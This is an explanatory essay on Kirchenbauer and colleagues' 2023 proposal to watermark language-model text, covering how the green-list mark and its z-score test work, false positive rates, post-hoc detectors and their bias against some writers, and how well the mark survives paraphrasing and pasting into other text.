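# John Kirchenbauer's case for watermarking AI-generated text

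## What harms did Kirchenbauer and his coauthors want to reduce?

John Kirchenbauer, a computer science researcher at the University of Maryland, is the first author of two 2023 papers written with Geiping and other colleagues. They argue that a language model should put a hidden statistical mark into its text as it writes, so that someone can later check where the text came from. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, *A Watermark for Large Language Models* proposed such a mark and a test for finding it. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. In June, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* followed up by studying whether the mark survives when people or other programs rewrite the text.

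Kirchenbauer did this work as a PhD student in the lab of Tom Goldstein, a coauthor of both papers. He had previously been a research engineer at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The University of Maryland's profile, *John Kirchenbauer*, describes his early PhD work as finding ways to tell human-made content from AI output, and adds that with ChatGPT, "all of a sudden, that became a very practical challenge." On his personal page, though, Kirchenbauer says his main interest is whether language models have begun to reason or have only memorised the web.

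### How a model writes, and some terms

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a typical model has a vocabulary of 50,000 or more tokens. At each step, the model uses the user's prompt and the text it has written so far to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities. The probability of token k is exp(l_k) divided by the sum of exp(l_i) over the whole vocabulary, where l_k is the score of token k. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 73 and 27 percent. The software then either draws a token at random according to the probabilities or takes the most likely one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

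Kirchenbauer and his coauthors use the fact that several tokens would often do about equally well. At each step, their method nudges the model towards a randomly chosen part of the vocabulary, so the favoured tokens accumulate over a passage.

Provenance here means whether a language model produced a text and, if so, which one. A watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice, added while the text is being generated, that readers cannot see but a detector can test for. A post-hoc detector is software that judges a finished text without relying on a watermark. Both approaches can produce a false positive, which means flagging human-written text as machine-generated. Kirchenbauer and colleagues write that every such error "can be extremely harmful", since it may amount to an accusation against a real person.

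### The list of harms

In their January 2023 paper, Kirchenbauer and his coauthors warn of social engineering and election manipulation through automated accounts on social media. They also list fake news, fake web content, and cheating on essays and programming assignments. Their last concern is a harm that requires no bad intent. As synthetic text spreads across the web, people who assemble training data for future models will pick it up, and the authors consider it often worse than human writing. For these reasons, they argue that the ability to "detect and audit" machine-generated text is a key principle of harm reduction.

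In the reliability paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues add fake product reviews, machine-written Wikipedia text and targeted phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to people in vulnerable groups) to the list of harms. For these they cite mostly journalism and commentary: a CNBC report on Amazon reviews, a Vice article on Wikipedia, and a blog post on phishing that the security writer Bruce Schneier published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They also argue more generally that if people can track and document machine text now, they will be better placed to deal with problems that nobody has yet observed. These possible future problems include a web full of machine-written blogs and polluted training data, which the January paper treated as already on its way.

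The list of harms did not change between the June 2023 version and the final one, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2024) published at ICLR, another machine learning conference, but the emphasis did. The earlier version closes on a technical point, that the false positive rate holds steady even when editing has weakened the watermark. The final version adds a statement on social effects. In it, Kirchenbauer and colleagues concede that a sufficiently motivated attacker can break a watermark, and they base more of their case on text that nobody is trying to disguise. Machine text had been mostly undetectable by default, they write, and with good watermarks it would take active effort to make it undetectable. They are also less enthusiastic about classroom use than the first paper's mention of cheating would suggest, and an appendix discusses tracing generated text and removing it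 from training data.

This is a more modest aim than stopping election bots, and I think (to judge from the list) a better fit.

Someone who runs a bot network has a strong reason to remove a watermark or use a model without one, but a small business owner who uses a chatbot to write the company's web page has little reason to do either.

Early press coverage still emphasised classroom use. Heikkilä's *A watermark for chatbots can spot text written by an AI* (MIT Technology Review, 27 January 2023) presented the tool as a way to help teachers fight plagiarism and social media platforms fight disinformation bots. "Right now, it's the Wild West," Kirchenbauer said in the article, part of which the university's AI institute, TRAILS, reprinted as *A Watermark for Chatbots Can Expose Text Written By AI*. He hoped that watermarking might give detection efforts the edge, and said his team could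 adapt the tool to any model that predicts the next word. Goldstein discussed the method that March in a podcast episode whose title also emphasised plagiarism, TWIML AI's *Watermarking Large Language Models to Fight Plagiarism with Tom Goldstein* (2023).

### Has machine text flooded the web?

The reliability paper's abstract warns that machine-generated text could "flood the internet with spam, social media bots, and valueless content." Kirchenbauer and his coauthors were largely right about the quantity. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages from snapshots of Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. It estimates that about 24 percent of pages in the last snapshot contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early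 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The growth is uneven. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. Among the least connected, which include small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, 27.5 percent of pages contained AI text, compared with 11.6 percent among the most connected. The two least connected groups account for nearly four-fifths of the overall increase. Visokay and colleagues also cite an audit of 186,000 articles in American newspapers from summer 2025, which found signs of AI use in roughly 9 percent, mostly in small local outlets.

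However, Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that primarily AI-generated articles made up 35.9 percent of new English-language articles within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48 percent within two years, according to counts by the search-marketing firm Graphite. The share has hovered around half since early 2025 and was 49.9 percent in the first quarter of 2026. That is far below Europol's 2022 estimate that AI would generate 90 percent of online content by 2026, cited in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

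The plateau and the acceleration can both be real. Graphite measures new articles, while Visokay and colleagues measure everything on the web at a given moment, including old pages, other languages and text that a person wrote and a model only revised. If half of all new articles are machine-written, the machine-written share of the whole web will keep rising for years. That alone would not explain why the rise has sped up, but much of the growth is on shop and company sites, which Graphite does not count.

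How many people see AI-generated articles depends partly on how search engines rank them. Graphite's researchers suspect that publishers limited their output because AI articles do badly in search results, but the evidence on that point conflicts. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) analysed 10,232 websites that Bing returned for 2,000 article titles from the how-to site WikiHow. About 10 percent were mostly machine-written, against 4.3 percent in a random sample of the web, and there was no significant sign that Bing ranked the machine-written sites lower.

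None of these counts measures harm. A dog-walking service whose owner had a chatbot describe its prices counts as much as a fake news site. There was little early evidence that influence campaigns, the first harm Kirchenbauer and his coauthors listed, achieved much with AI-generated text. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that it had disrupted five covert operations that used its models, and that none appeared to have gained a meaningfully larger audience from using them. But OpenAI was judging the effects of its own product, its report covered only the operations it had caught, and the report is too old to show how later campaigns have fared. Audience size is also only part of the concern. The New York Times' *How ChatGPT Could Embed a ‘Watermark’ in the Text It Generates* described a misleading idea that suddenly appears in posts across the internet, where readers cannot tell whether it is spreading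 by itself or someone has generated the posts to fake its popularity.

### Does machine text spoil training data?

In the January 2023 paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues say that synthetic data "must be detected and excluded before model training." They cite OpenAI's paper on Whisper, a speech recognition system. Whisper's developers had found that many transcripts on the web were the output of other speech recognition programs, and removed them so that Whisper would not learn those programs' mistakes. This is a good reason to filter out the output of a poor system, but weak support for excluding all machine-generated text.

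In May 2023, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made a more general argument in *The Curse of Recursion*, which the reliability paper cites. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. The models got worse with each generation, partly because any finite batch of text will leave out some rare words and facts by chance, and the next model cannot learn what is missing from its data. Over many rounds, the unusual material disappears and errors build up, which researchers call model collapse. However, the damage was much smaller when a tenth of the original human data stayed in the training set.

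Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues pressed that point in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), objecting that the alarming results came from discarding the old data at every round, whereas on the real web new text joins what is already there. When they let human and synthetic data accumulate together, the models' performance stopped deteriorating. For linear regression, a simple statistical model, they proved that the error stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are, even though the human share of the data keeps shrinking. These results answer the fear of runaway collapse, but they don't establish that the added machine text is harmless, since a bounded error can still be larger than it would have been with human data alone.

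Meanwhile, laboratories have begun deliberately training on synthetic text. Microsoft's technical report on Phi-4, a language model released in December 2024, says that synthetic data made up about 40 percent of the training mixture. Much of it was exercises and worked reasoning that the developers had models write for this purpose. Phi-4 did better on science and mathematics questions than the larger model that had produced much of this material. So the blanket instruction to exclude synthetic data has not held up.

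The case for identifying synthetic text is stronger than the case for excluding it. Microsoft's developers knew where their exercises came from and could choose, check and discard them. Someone who collects pages from the web doesn't know where the text came from, and may include the output of an old or unreliable system without being able to give it less weight. Visokay and colleagues add that because web text is a main source of training data, earlier models increasingly shape the style and conventions of later ones. A developer might want to encourage or limit that influence, and would need to know which text is synthetic to do so. On this reading, the reliability paper's phrase "to track and document" describes the aim better than the earlier demand for exclusion, and it lets developers decide what to do with the text.

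## Why mark text as it is generated instead of judging it afterwards?

A developer or teacher could use a post-hoc detector to check whether a text is synthetic without help from the company behind the model, and several such detectors existed by January 2023. But Kirchenbauer and colleagues expected these detectors to get worse as language models improved, and to make mistakes most often for people who write in unusual ways.

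### The argument against post-hoc detectors

A post-hoc detector works only if machine text differs measurably from human text. A common measure is perplexity, which is how unlikely a text is according to a language model. Models tend to generate likely tokens, so their output usually has low perplexity, and that perplexity varies less from sentence to sentence than it does in human writing. GPTZero, then a new detector, relied on both differences.

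Developers train language models to predict human text, so a better model's output should be harder to distinguish from human writing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues cited 2022 research in which methods that could detect the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, were already less reliable on that of its successor, GPT-3. They warned that further progress "may make detection infeasible."

As the difference shrinks, whoever runs the detector has to either miss more machine text or wrongly flag more people. Software that looks for predictable wording will tend to flag people whose wording is predictable, such as those writing in a second language with a limited vocabulary. Kirchenbauer and colleagues named non-native speakers and people who write with the help of software as particularly at risk. They had little evidence for this at the time, and their source for the danger to students was a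 tweet.

Better evidence came later in 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English-exam essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. As Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) recount in *Different Time, Different Language*, the detectors flagged an average of 61.3 percent of the Chinese students' essays and 5.1 percent of the Americans'. All seven flagged the same fifth of the Chinese students' essays, which had low perplexity. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that includes the original study, reports that the detectors flagged more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified their vocabulary. They flagged far fewer of the Chinese students' essays after ChatGPT enriched theirs, which means a student could make an essay less likely to be flagged by having a chatbot rework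 it.

### How the watermark works

Kirchenbauer and his coauthors' alternative is to create a difference on purpose. Their software does the following for every token:

1. It runs the previous token through a hash function, a procedure that turns an input into a random-looking number but always gives the same number for the same input.
2. It uses that number to start a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a fraction γ (gamma) of all tokens.
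3. It adds a constant δ (delta) to the score of every green token, then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula as usual.
4. It draws the next token according to those probabilities and starts again.

An operator can also mix a secret key into the hash, so that nobody without the key can reconstruct the lists.

In the earlier two-token example, the scores were 2 and 1. If only the second token is green and δ is 2, its score rises to 3 and its probability rises from about 27 to 73 percent. But if the scores had been 10 and 1, the first token would still have a probability above 99.9 percent. The watermark therefore affects the choice of token much more when several would do than when one is clearly right. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a simpler version that bans red tokens altogether, which can stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

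To check a text, the detector repeats the first two steps for each token and counts how many tokens are green. This requires the hash function, the random number generator and the key (if there is one), but not the language model, so a social media platform could run the test with little computing power. The detector doesn't need δ either, so a company could use a weaker watermark for computer code than for prose and check both with the same software.

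Someone who writes without knowing the lists can't favour green tokens, whatever their style. If the lists are the same size, their text will be "basically half green and half red," as Kirchenbauer said in a 2025 talk hosted by the software company Arize. He said the aim was to preserve a gap between human and machine text, so that detection remains possible as models become more fluent.

### From a count to a false positive rate

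The detector has to decide whether a text contains too many green tokens to be a coincidence. It does so with a z-score:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens counted, and γ is the green list's share of the vocabulary. About γT tokens would be green by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically differs from γT. A z-score of 4 means the count is four standard deviations above the number expected by chance.

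In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' first example, a model wrote 36 tokens with γ set to 0.25. The expected number of green tokens by chance is 9, with a standard deviation of √6.75, or about 2.6. The text contained 28, which is 19 more than expected, so z is about 7.3 (7.4 in the paper). Kirchenbauer and colleagues put the probability of such a result in human text at 6 in 100 trillion.

For their main experiment, Kirchenbauer and his colleagues took news-like texts from C4, a large collection of web pages, and cut off the end of each. They had OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, write new endings of about 200 tokens, and used the original endings as examples of human writing. With γ at 0.5 and δ at 2, the machine endings averaged 159.5 green tokens, compared with 100 expected by chance. The detector flagged any text with a z-score above 4, which takes about 128 green tokens. It caught 98.4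 percent of roughly 500 machine endings and flagged none of the human ones. Most of the endings it missed were low-entropy text, such as near-copies of articles that the model had memorised. With a weaker watermark, where δ was 1, the detector missed almost a quarter of the machine endings.

In theory, a z-score threshold of 4 gives a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, so a school system that tested a million human essays would wrongly flag about 30. At the 5.1 percent error rate that Liang and colleagues found for the American pupils, a detector would wrongly flag 51,000. The operator can also choose a stricter threshold before testing anything. A threshold of 5 should in theory give less than one false positive in a million essays, and in the experiment it only lowered the detection rate from 98.4 to 97.8 percent.

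### Is the real rate that low?

Five hundred human passages are far too few to confirm a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000. Even if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a test that size would probably produce no false positives. The claim therefore rests on the theory, which treats each token as an independent draw, like a coin toss.

Human writing breaks that assumption whenever it repeats a phrase. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", it's green every time, so an article that uses the full name thirty times gets thirty green tokens from one chance assignment. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested counting each repeated phrase only once, so that after its first appearance, "Barack Obama" adds nothing to either G or T. They also suggested using several previous tokens to choose the lists, since longer phrases repeat less often.

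To check how much this matters, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, 2023) tested 100,000 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens with ten different keys each, which gave a million results on unmarked text for every setting. With the plain z-score, false positives were much more common than the theory predicts. Some errors were extreme. For example, an entry on a genus of insects repeated the same formatting tokens so often that the calculated probability of unmarked text scoring that high by chance was 1 in 10²¹.

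Fernandez and colleagues fixed this with two changes. First, they counted each repeated phrase only once, a method they noted was in the original paper but wasn't used in its further experiments. Second, they replaced the z-score's bell-curve approximation with the exact binomial formula, which is also used to calculate the chance of getting a given number of heads in a series of coin tosses. For the 36-token example, the exact probability is about 5 in 100 billion, several hundred times higher than the paper's figure. With both changes, the measured and predicted rates matched, except for a slight excess when the same green list applied to every token. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) also report well-calibrated error rates for a newer watermark from Meta that chooses tokens differently, but this isn't an independent check because Fernandez co-wrote the paper.

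So the low rate is achievable, but the detector that Kirchenbauer and his coauthors used in their main experiment didn't guarantee it.

*Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) proves that the upper limit on false positives rises with the number of keys a detector tries. If a company gave each of 1,000 customers a separate key and tested an essay against all of them at a threshold of 4, the chance of at least one false match would be about 3 percent. The usual remedy is to raise the threshold to account for the number of tests, which makes the detector somewhat less sensitive.

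A watermark also helps people who write with software less than it helps non-native speakers who write alone. If someone drafts an essay and has a watermarked model rewrite it, the detector may well flag the result. The flag would correctly show that a model generated the wording, but not whose ideas the essay contains.

### Has progress made post-hoc detection infeasible?

The pessimism of early 2023 was reasonable. Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector* cites a study from that year that tested 14 tools and found them "neither accurate nor reliable." But two of Kirchenbauer's coauthors, Tom Goldstein and Jonas Geiping, kept working on the problem, and in 2024 they and other colleagues published Binoculars, a zero-shot detector that compares the probabilities two language models give to the same text.

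Commercial detectors have since become much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés, and had four recent models write matching versions. At a middle threshold, the commercial detector Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed 1.3 to 2.7 percent of the AI passages, depending on which model wrote them. Two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and Originality.ai, wrongly flagged 0.7 percent and 0.1 percent of the human passages. An open detector trained on GPT-2 output flagged 95 percent of them, so the 2023 warning still holds for detectors that nobody updates.

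The research group Epoch AI ran a harder test with the versions available in June 2026. It used 495 passages of about 500 words each, written by 99 established authors before ChatGPT. Three leading models wrote some passages from a short, plain prompt and others in imitation of a particular author's style.

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Style imitations missed |
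|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 |

Progress has not yet made detection infeasible, at least for text that nobody has tried to disguise. The 2023 argument relied on the assumption that better models would write more like people, but companies train chatbots to be helpful, clear and polite as well as to imitate human text, which probably gives them a recognisable style of their own. The imitation results fit this explanation, because the detectors missed 10 to 18 percent of passages, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones, when the models moved away from their usual style. Models do seem able to write less detectably, though they rarely do so by default.

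Some organisations now trust post-hoc detectors enough to act on them. The chairs of the position paper track at NeurIPS (2026), a major machine learning conference, rejected 178 submissions, 18.4 percent of the total, largely because of scores from the detector Pangram. They had first run it on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, and it marked less than half of the text as AI-generated in every one. In April 2026 the writer Tim Requarth, who had criticised the company, added a correction to *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, conceding that Pangram is quite accurate on text written entirely by a major model.

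Pangram's claimed false positive rate is close to the watermark's theoretical one. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives a rate of 1 in 25,000 for academic essays, or 40 in a million, compared with about 30 in a million for a watermark with a threshold of 4. The article contrasts Pangram's rate with the 0.51 percent, or 5,100 in a million, reported by its competitor Turnitin. But Pangram's figure comes from the company's own test, and the independent tests are too small to confirm it. Finding no errors in 1,992 passages is still compatible with a rate of about 1 in 700.

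### Do post-hoc detectors still penalise unusual writers?

Not every detector shows the bias that Liang and colleagues found. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin responded to their study by reporting that its software treated non-native writers differently only in texts under 300 words. Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech and found no systematic bias in three kinds of detector. The non-native speakers' essays had higher perplexity than the native speakers' essays. A limited vocabulary makes writing more predictable, but grammatical mistakes make it less so, and Czech grammar offers more chances to make them.

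Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 openly available detectors on more than 100,000 documents that non-native speakers had sent to an English editing service before ChatGPT existed. The false positive rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and Binoculars had the lowest, which rounds to zero. However, the researchers applied the same threshold to every detector, which may suit some much better than others. They also included no AI-generated text, so their results don't show how much of it Binoculars would have missed. eSchool News' *Study AI detection software varies in effectiveness* (2025) describes an earlier comparison of five detectors, including Binoculars, with five human experts. Pangram was the only detector to outperform every expert.

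Park and colleagues also isolated the effect of style by comparing versions of the same documents from before and after a human editor worked on them. The author and content stayed the same, but editing raised the false positive rate of a detector called Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2 to 31.6 percent and lowered that of another, MAGE, from 16.7 to 7.6 percent. This supports the 2023 argument that the results of many post-hoc detectors still depend on how a person writes, which is the point that matters most for fairness.

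Good average results can therefore hide a high error rate for one kind of writing. In Epoch AI's test, Originality.ai wrongly flagged about 1 percent of blog and scientific passages but 10 percent of fiction. A simple detector that Al Ali and colleagues trained on Czech newspapers, magazines and books flagged 80 percent of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021. For autistic writers, *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* reports only anecdotes of false accusations, so nobody yet knows how large the problem is.

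Even a very accurate detector can give results that are hard to interpret. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (2026), the essayist Freddie deBoer reports that Pangram classified a section of about 300 words from one of his essays as entirely AI-written, with high confidence. When he submitted the whole essay of about 5,000 words, Pangram classified everything as human. DeBoer says he wrote all of it himself, but he couldn't tell from the scores why Pangram had flagged the section. With a watermark, someone who holds the key can list the green tokens, check for repeated phrases and recalculate the probability of a coincidence.

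## What weakens the watermark, and what does it cost?

Someone who holds the key can recalculate that probability only if the text has enough surplus green tokens to count, and some text has hardly any. Kirchenbauer and his coauthors concede this early in their first paper and give two examples, the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and a line of code that adds up the numbers in a list. Nearly everyone who saw the start of either one would continue it the same way.

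### Text that leaves the model no choice

Low-entropy text, in which the preceding words almost determine the next one, is hard to watermark for two reasons. A person and a model would write the same words, so the words are no evidence of who wrote them. A watermark strong enough to change those words would also damage the text, for example by misquoting a sentence or breaking a program. The green list barely affects near-certain tokens, so it avoids this damage but leaves almost no watermark.

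To work out how much signal a text can carry, Kirchenbauer and colleagues define a quantity called spike entropy. For one step of generation it is:

S = Σ p_k / (1 + m·p_k)

Here p_k is the probability of token k, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and m is a constant that depends on γ and δ. S is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. With γ at 0.5 and δ at 2, m is about 0.76, and S can range from 0.57 to almost 1. Kirchenbauer and his coauthors prove that a marked text of T tokens will contain, on average, at least 0.88 × T × S green tokens. For 200 tokens at the lowest possible S, this comes to 100, the number expected by chance. The texts in their main experiment had an average S of 0.807, for which the formula gives a minimum average of 142 green tokens, and the model produced an average of 159.5.

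The texts the detector missed were near the bottom of this scale. For one of them, the model had apparently memorised a local sports report and continued a player's quotation word for word. That text had an S of 0.58 and a z-score of −1.13, which means it had slightly fewer green tokens than expected by chance. An ice hockey report full of dates and times in a fixed format scored only 2.40. By contrast, a passage about the Bee Gees, in which the model could invent albums and awards, scored 12.73. Of the 500 texts, the detector caught all 375 with the highest entropy.

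In the reliability paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues repeated the test on computer code, legal documents, medical papers, patents and Wikipedia articles. The watermark was weakest in code, followed by legal text. It was also weaker in text from Vicuna, a version of Meta's Llama model trained to follow instructions, than in text from Llama itself, probably because this training makes a model's next word more predictable. This is a problem for the method because most people use models trained this way. The mark was weaker still in short factual answers. When two chat models answered 1,000 trivia questions, their average z-scores were all below 1.3, far too low for detection.

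A low-entropy stretch does little harm in a longer passage with enough free choices elsewhere. But a company can't expect to trace a short function or a one-line answer.

### Strength against quality

An operator who wants more signal can raise δ, the boost to green tokens' scores. The watermark multiplies the odds of choosing a green token over a red one by e^δ, and in the first paper's main experiment, at a threshold of 4, the effect on detection was large:

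| δ | Odds of green over red multiplied by | Detected with γ = 0.5 | Detected with γ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 76.7% | 72.9% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.6% | 100% |

The watermark makes the model choose less likely words more often. Suppose that a model describing the weather would write "overcast" 60 percent of the time and "grey" 40 percent. With δ at 2, the probability of "overcast" rises to 92 percent if only "overcast" is green and falls to 17 percent if only "grey" is green. These average 54 percent, so "grey" becomes slightly more likely overall. With δ at 5, the average is almost exactly 50 percent, and the model's original probabilities hardly affect which word it writes.

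The watermark does no harm when it tips the choice between two equally good words. It can do damage when one word is clearly better but not certain, because a large δ can then push the model to the worse one. Kirchenbauer and colleagues prove that the watermark multiplies expected perplexity by at most 1 + (e^δ − 1)γ. With γ at 0.25, that limit is 2.6 for a δ of 2 and about 38 for a δ of 5. These are worst cases, and the typical increase is much lower, but the risk grows quickly with δ.

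A smaller green list (a lower γ) makes each green token stronger evidence of a watermark, because fewer would appear by chance. But it also leaves out the model's preferred word more often. In the first paper's tests on news text, a green list of one tenth of the vocabulary gave one of the best combinations of watermark strength and text quality.

At the usual strength (δ = 2), the watermark changed the two chat models' accuracy on the trivia questions by less than one percentage point. That is weak evidence about essays, since such short answers carried hardly any mark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also asked people to compare marked and unmarked answers to longer questions, and the unmarked answer was preferred in 61.58 percent of 177 ratings. For this test the researchers raised δ to 4, because Vicuna needed a stronger setting, and selected passages with z-scores above 9. The phrase "negligible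 impact on text quality" in the first paper's abstract is therefore too optimistic for a mark this strong.

### Changing only the source of randomness

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a way around this trade-off in 2022, before the green list paper appeared. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, takes the same general approach. Both methods keep the model's probabilities for the next word and change only how the software randomly picks from them.

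When a model gives "overcast" a 60 percent chance and "grey" 40 percent, the software normally uses a random number to pick one. These methods instead compute that number from a secret key and the preceding few words. In the simplest version, a number between 0 and 0.6 would produce "overcast" and a higher one "grey". Across many different sentences the model would still write "overcast" 60 percent of the time, but someone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether the words in a text fit them unusually well. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), which explains the company's version of SynthID-Text, compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players would notice nothing, but anyone who knew pi could later tell from the moves that the game had used it.

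Google DeepMind tested whether watermarking affects quality by serving a watermarked model to some users of its Gemini chatbot. Anthropic reports that there was no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that people who compared answers side by side in a controlled study saw no difference in quality either. Such ratings are crude and could miss a small loss, but they come from real use and match what one would expect from the method's design. The results are a strong reply to the charge that watermarking must make text worse, though DeepMind tested a different watermark from the one Kirchenbauer and his coauthors proposed.

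A watermark that keeps the model's probabilities unchanged doesn't solve the problem of low entropy. If a model is certain of the next word, every random number produces that word, so the word provides no evidence of the key. Anthropic gives the example of "Principia", which only "Mathematica" can follow in a sentence about Newton's most famous work, and says that code generally carries less of the mark than other text. The same is true of a human essay in which the model has corrected only the grammar. The operator of a green list can raise δ, accepting worse text in return for a stronger signal, but this method doesn't offer that option.

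### What happens when someone edits the text?

People who copy text from a chatbot often cut it, reword it or paste it into something longer. The first paper calculates the effect of editing on the version of the watermark that bans red tokens, with half the vocabulary green. An editor who knows the lists and changes 200 of 1,000 tokens can make at most 400 tokens red, since each change also affects the list for the next token. The remaining 600 green tokens still give a z-score of 6.3.

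The reliability paper replaced this arithmetic with experiments. Kirchenbauer and colleagues assumed that the editor knows about the watermark but not the key. They used Llama to write watermarked text, with γ at 0.25 and δ at 2, and then had two other models rewrite all of it. These were GPT-3.5, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, and Dipper, a model built for paraphrasing.

They measured detection mainly by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen marked text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.999 before any editing. After GPT-3.5 rewrote the texts, it stayed above 0.85 for those of about 200 tokens and above 0.9 for those that had started at 600. The second result is more impressive than it looks, because GPT-3.5 tended to summarise the longer texts, cutting them to about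 300 tokens.

The watermark survives because rewriting rarely replaces everything. A paraphrase keeps names, technical terms and stock phrases, and a single long word may consist of several tokens. Any sequence of tokens left intact keeps the same proportion of green tokens.

However, a high AUC does not guarantee useful detection at very low false positive rates, which were the watermark's main appeal. Suppose a school used a detector with an AUC of 0.85 and allowed only 1 false accusation per 1,000 human texts. If the scores of human and rewritten texts followed two bell curves of equal width, the school would catch only about 5 percent of the rewritten texts, not 85 percent. Real scores are less tidy because some rewrites keep much more of the original than others, so the true share may well be higher.

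### How much text is enough?

For this reason, Kirchenbauer and his coauthors argue that a single accuracy figure is the wrong way to judge a detector. They would rather ask how much text it needs. Suppose that after editing, green tokens are still more common than chance would predict by a fraction ε (epsilon), so that a text of T tokens contains γT(1 + ε) of them. Putting this count into the z-score formula and solving for T gives:

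T = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ)

With a threshold of 4 and γ at 0.25, the number of tokens needed is 48/ε². If 37.5 percent of the tokens are green, ε is 0.5 and the detector needs 192 tokens. If thorough editing brings the share down to 30 percent, ε is 0.2 and it needs 1,200. Halving the surplus of green tokens quadruples the amount of text needed. These figures are averages, so about half of the texts edited this heavily would still fall short of the threshold at 1,200 tokens.

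In the human experiment, fourteen graduate students rewrote Vicuna's answers to questions from a Reddit forum, with instructions to remove the watermark while keeping the meaning and length. The researchers paid them and offered three $100 gift certificates to the best performers. The students removed more of the watermark than either program did, but the detector still recognised their texts after about 800 tokens (roughly 600 words) on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. If γ was 0.25 here too, the formula implies that about 31 or 32 percent of their tokens were still green.

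That is a good result for the watermark, but the students started from text with the unusually strong mark described above. A company that used a weaker one to protect quality would need more text to detect it. An average across fourteen people also gives little information about the most skilful of them.

The formula also implies that the watermark is harder to detect in short texts. In a product review of 100 tokens, more than 42 percent of the tokens would have to be green after editing for the watermark to be detected. Fake reviews and bot posts, both on the list of harms, are often about that short. A platform could pool many posts from one account, but it would first need a reason to suspect that account. The method is much better suited to essays and web articles because they are longer.

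### Is watermarking the most reliable method?

Kirchenbauer and colleagues call watermarking the most reliable approach in their study. They compared it with three others:

- DetectGPT is a zero-shot detector. It makes small changes to a text and checks whether a language model finds the original more probable than the altered versions, as tends to happen with machine text.
- RADAR is a post-hoc detector that its developers trained against a paraphrasing model, so that it would learn to recognise reworded text.
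- Retrieval requires the company to store everything its model has ever written. The detector then searches this database for close matches.

Retrieval did as well as the watermark or better on text that GPT-3.5 or Dipper had rewritten. This makes sense because a paraphrase keeps the meaning and many of the key words, which retrieval uses to find matches. RADAR was also reasonably effective, but DetectGPT did poorly throughout.

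Watermarking outperformed retrieval when the researchers pasted marked passages into human writing. As the surrounding text grows, the document resembles the stored original less, so its retrieval score falls. The researchers had developed a watermark detector called WinMax, which looks for the stretch of text with the highest z-score and can therefore find one marked paragraph in a long article. Trying so many stretches raises the risk of a chance match, so they set its threshold by running it on unmarked text. WinMax was clearly better than the plain z-score when only a tenth of the document was marked, but the two performed about equally well at higher proportions.

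The comparison didn't test every method under the same conditions. For retrieval and DetectGPT, the researchers pasted the passages into other machine-written text on the same subject instead of human text, which they admit was probably too generous to those methods. That makes the watermark's win more convincing. However, RADAR could process only the first 512 tokens of a 1,000-token document, and retrieval had to match whole documents. A retrieval system that searched paragraph by paragraph might have done much better, but the researchers didn't test one.

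So the verdict holds for mixed documents and for how detection improves with length, but not for paraphrased text, where retrieval was at least as good. It also doesn't cover the commercial post-hoc detectors that have done very well since.

The paper also contradicts itself on how detectable the watermark is after pasting. The introduction reports an AUC above 0.95 when 150 of a text's 600 tokens are marked. The results section reports that when a quarter of the text is marked, the AUC falls below 0.7 for 200 tokens and below 0.85 for 600. The two 600-token cases have the same conditions, but neither the main text nor the appendix explains the difference. The choice of detector can't explain it, since the two detectors perform alike at this level.

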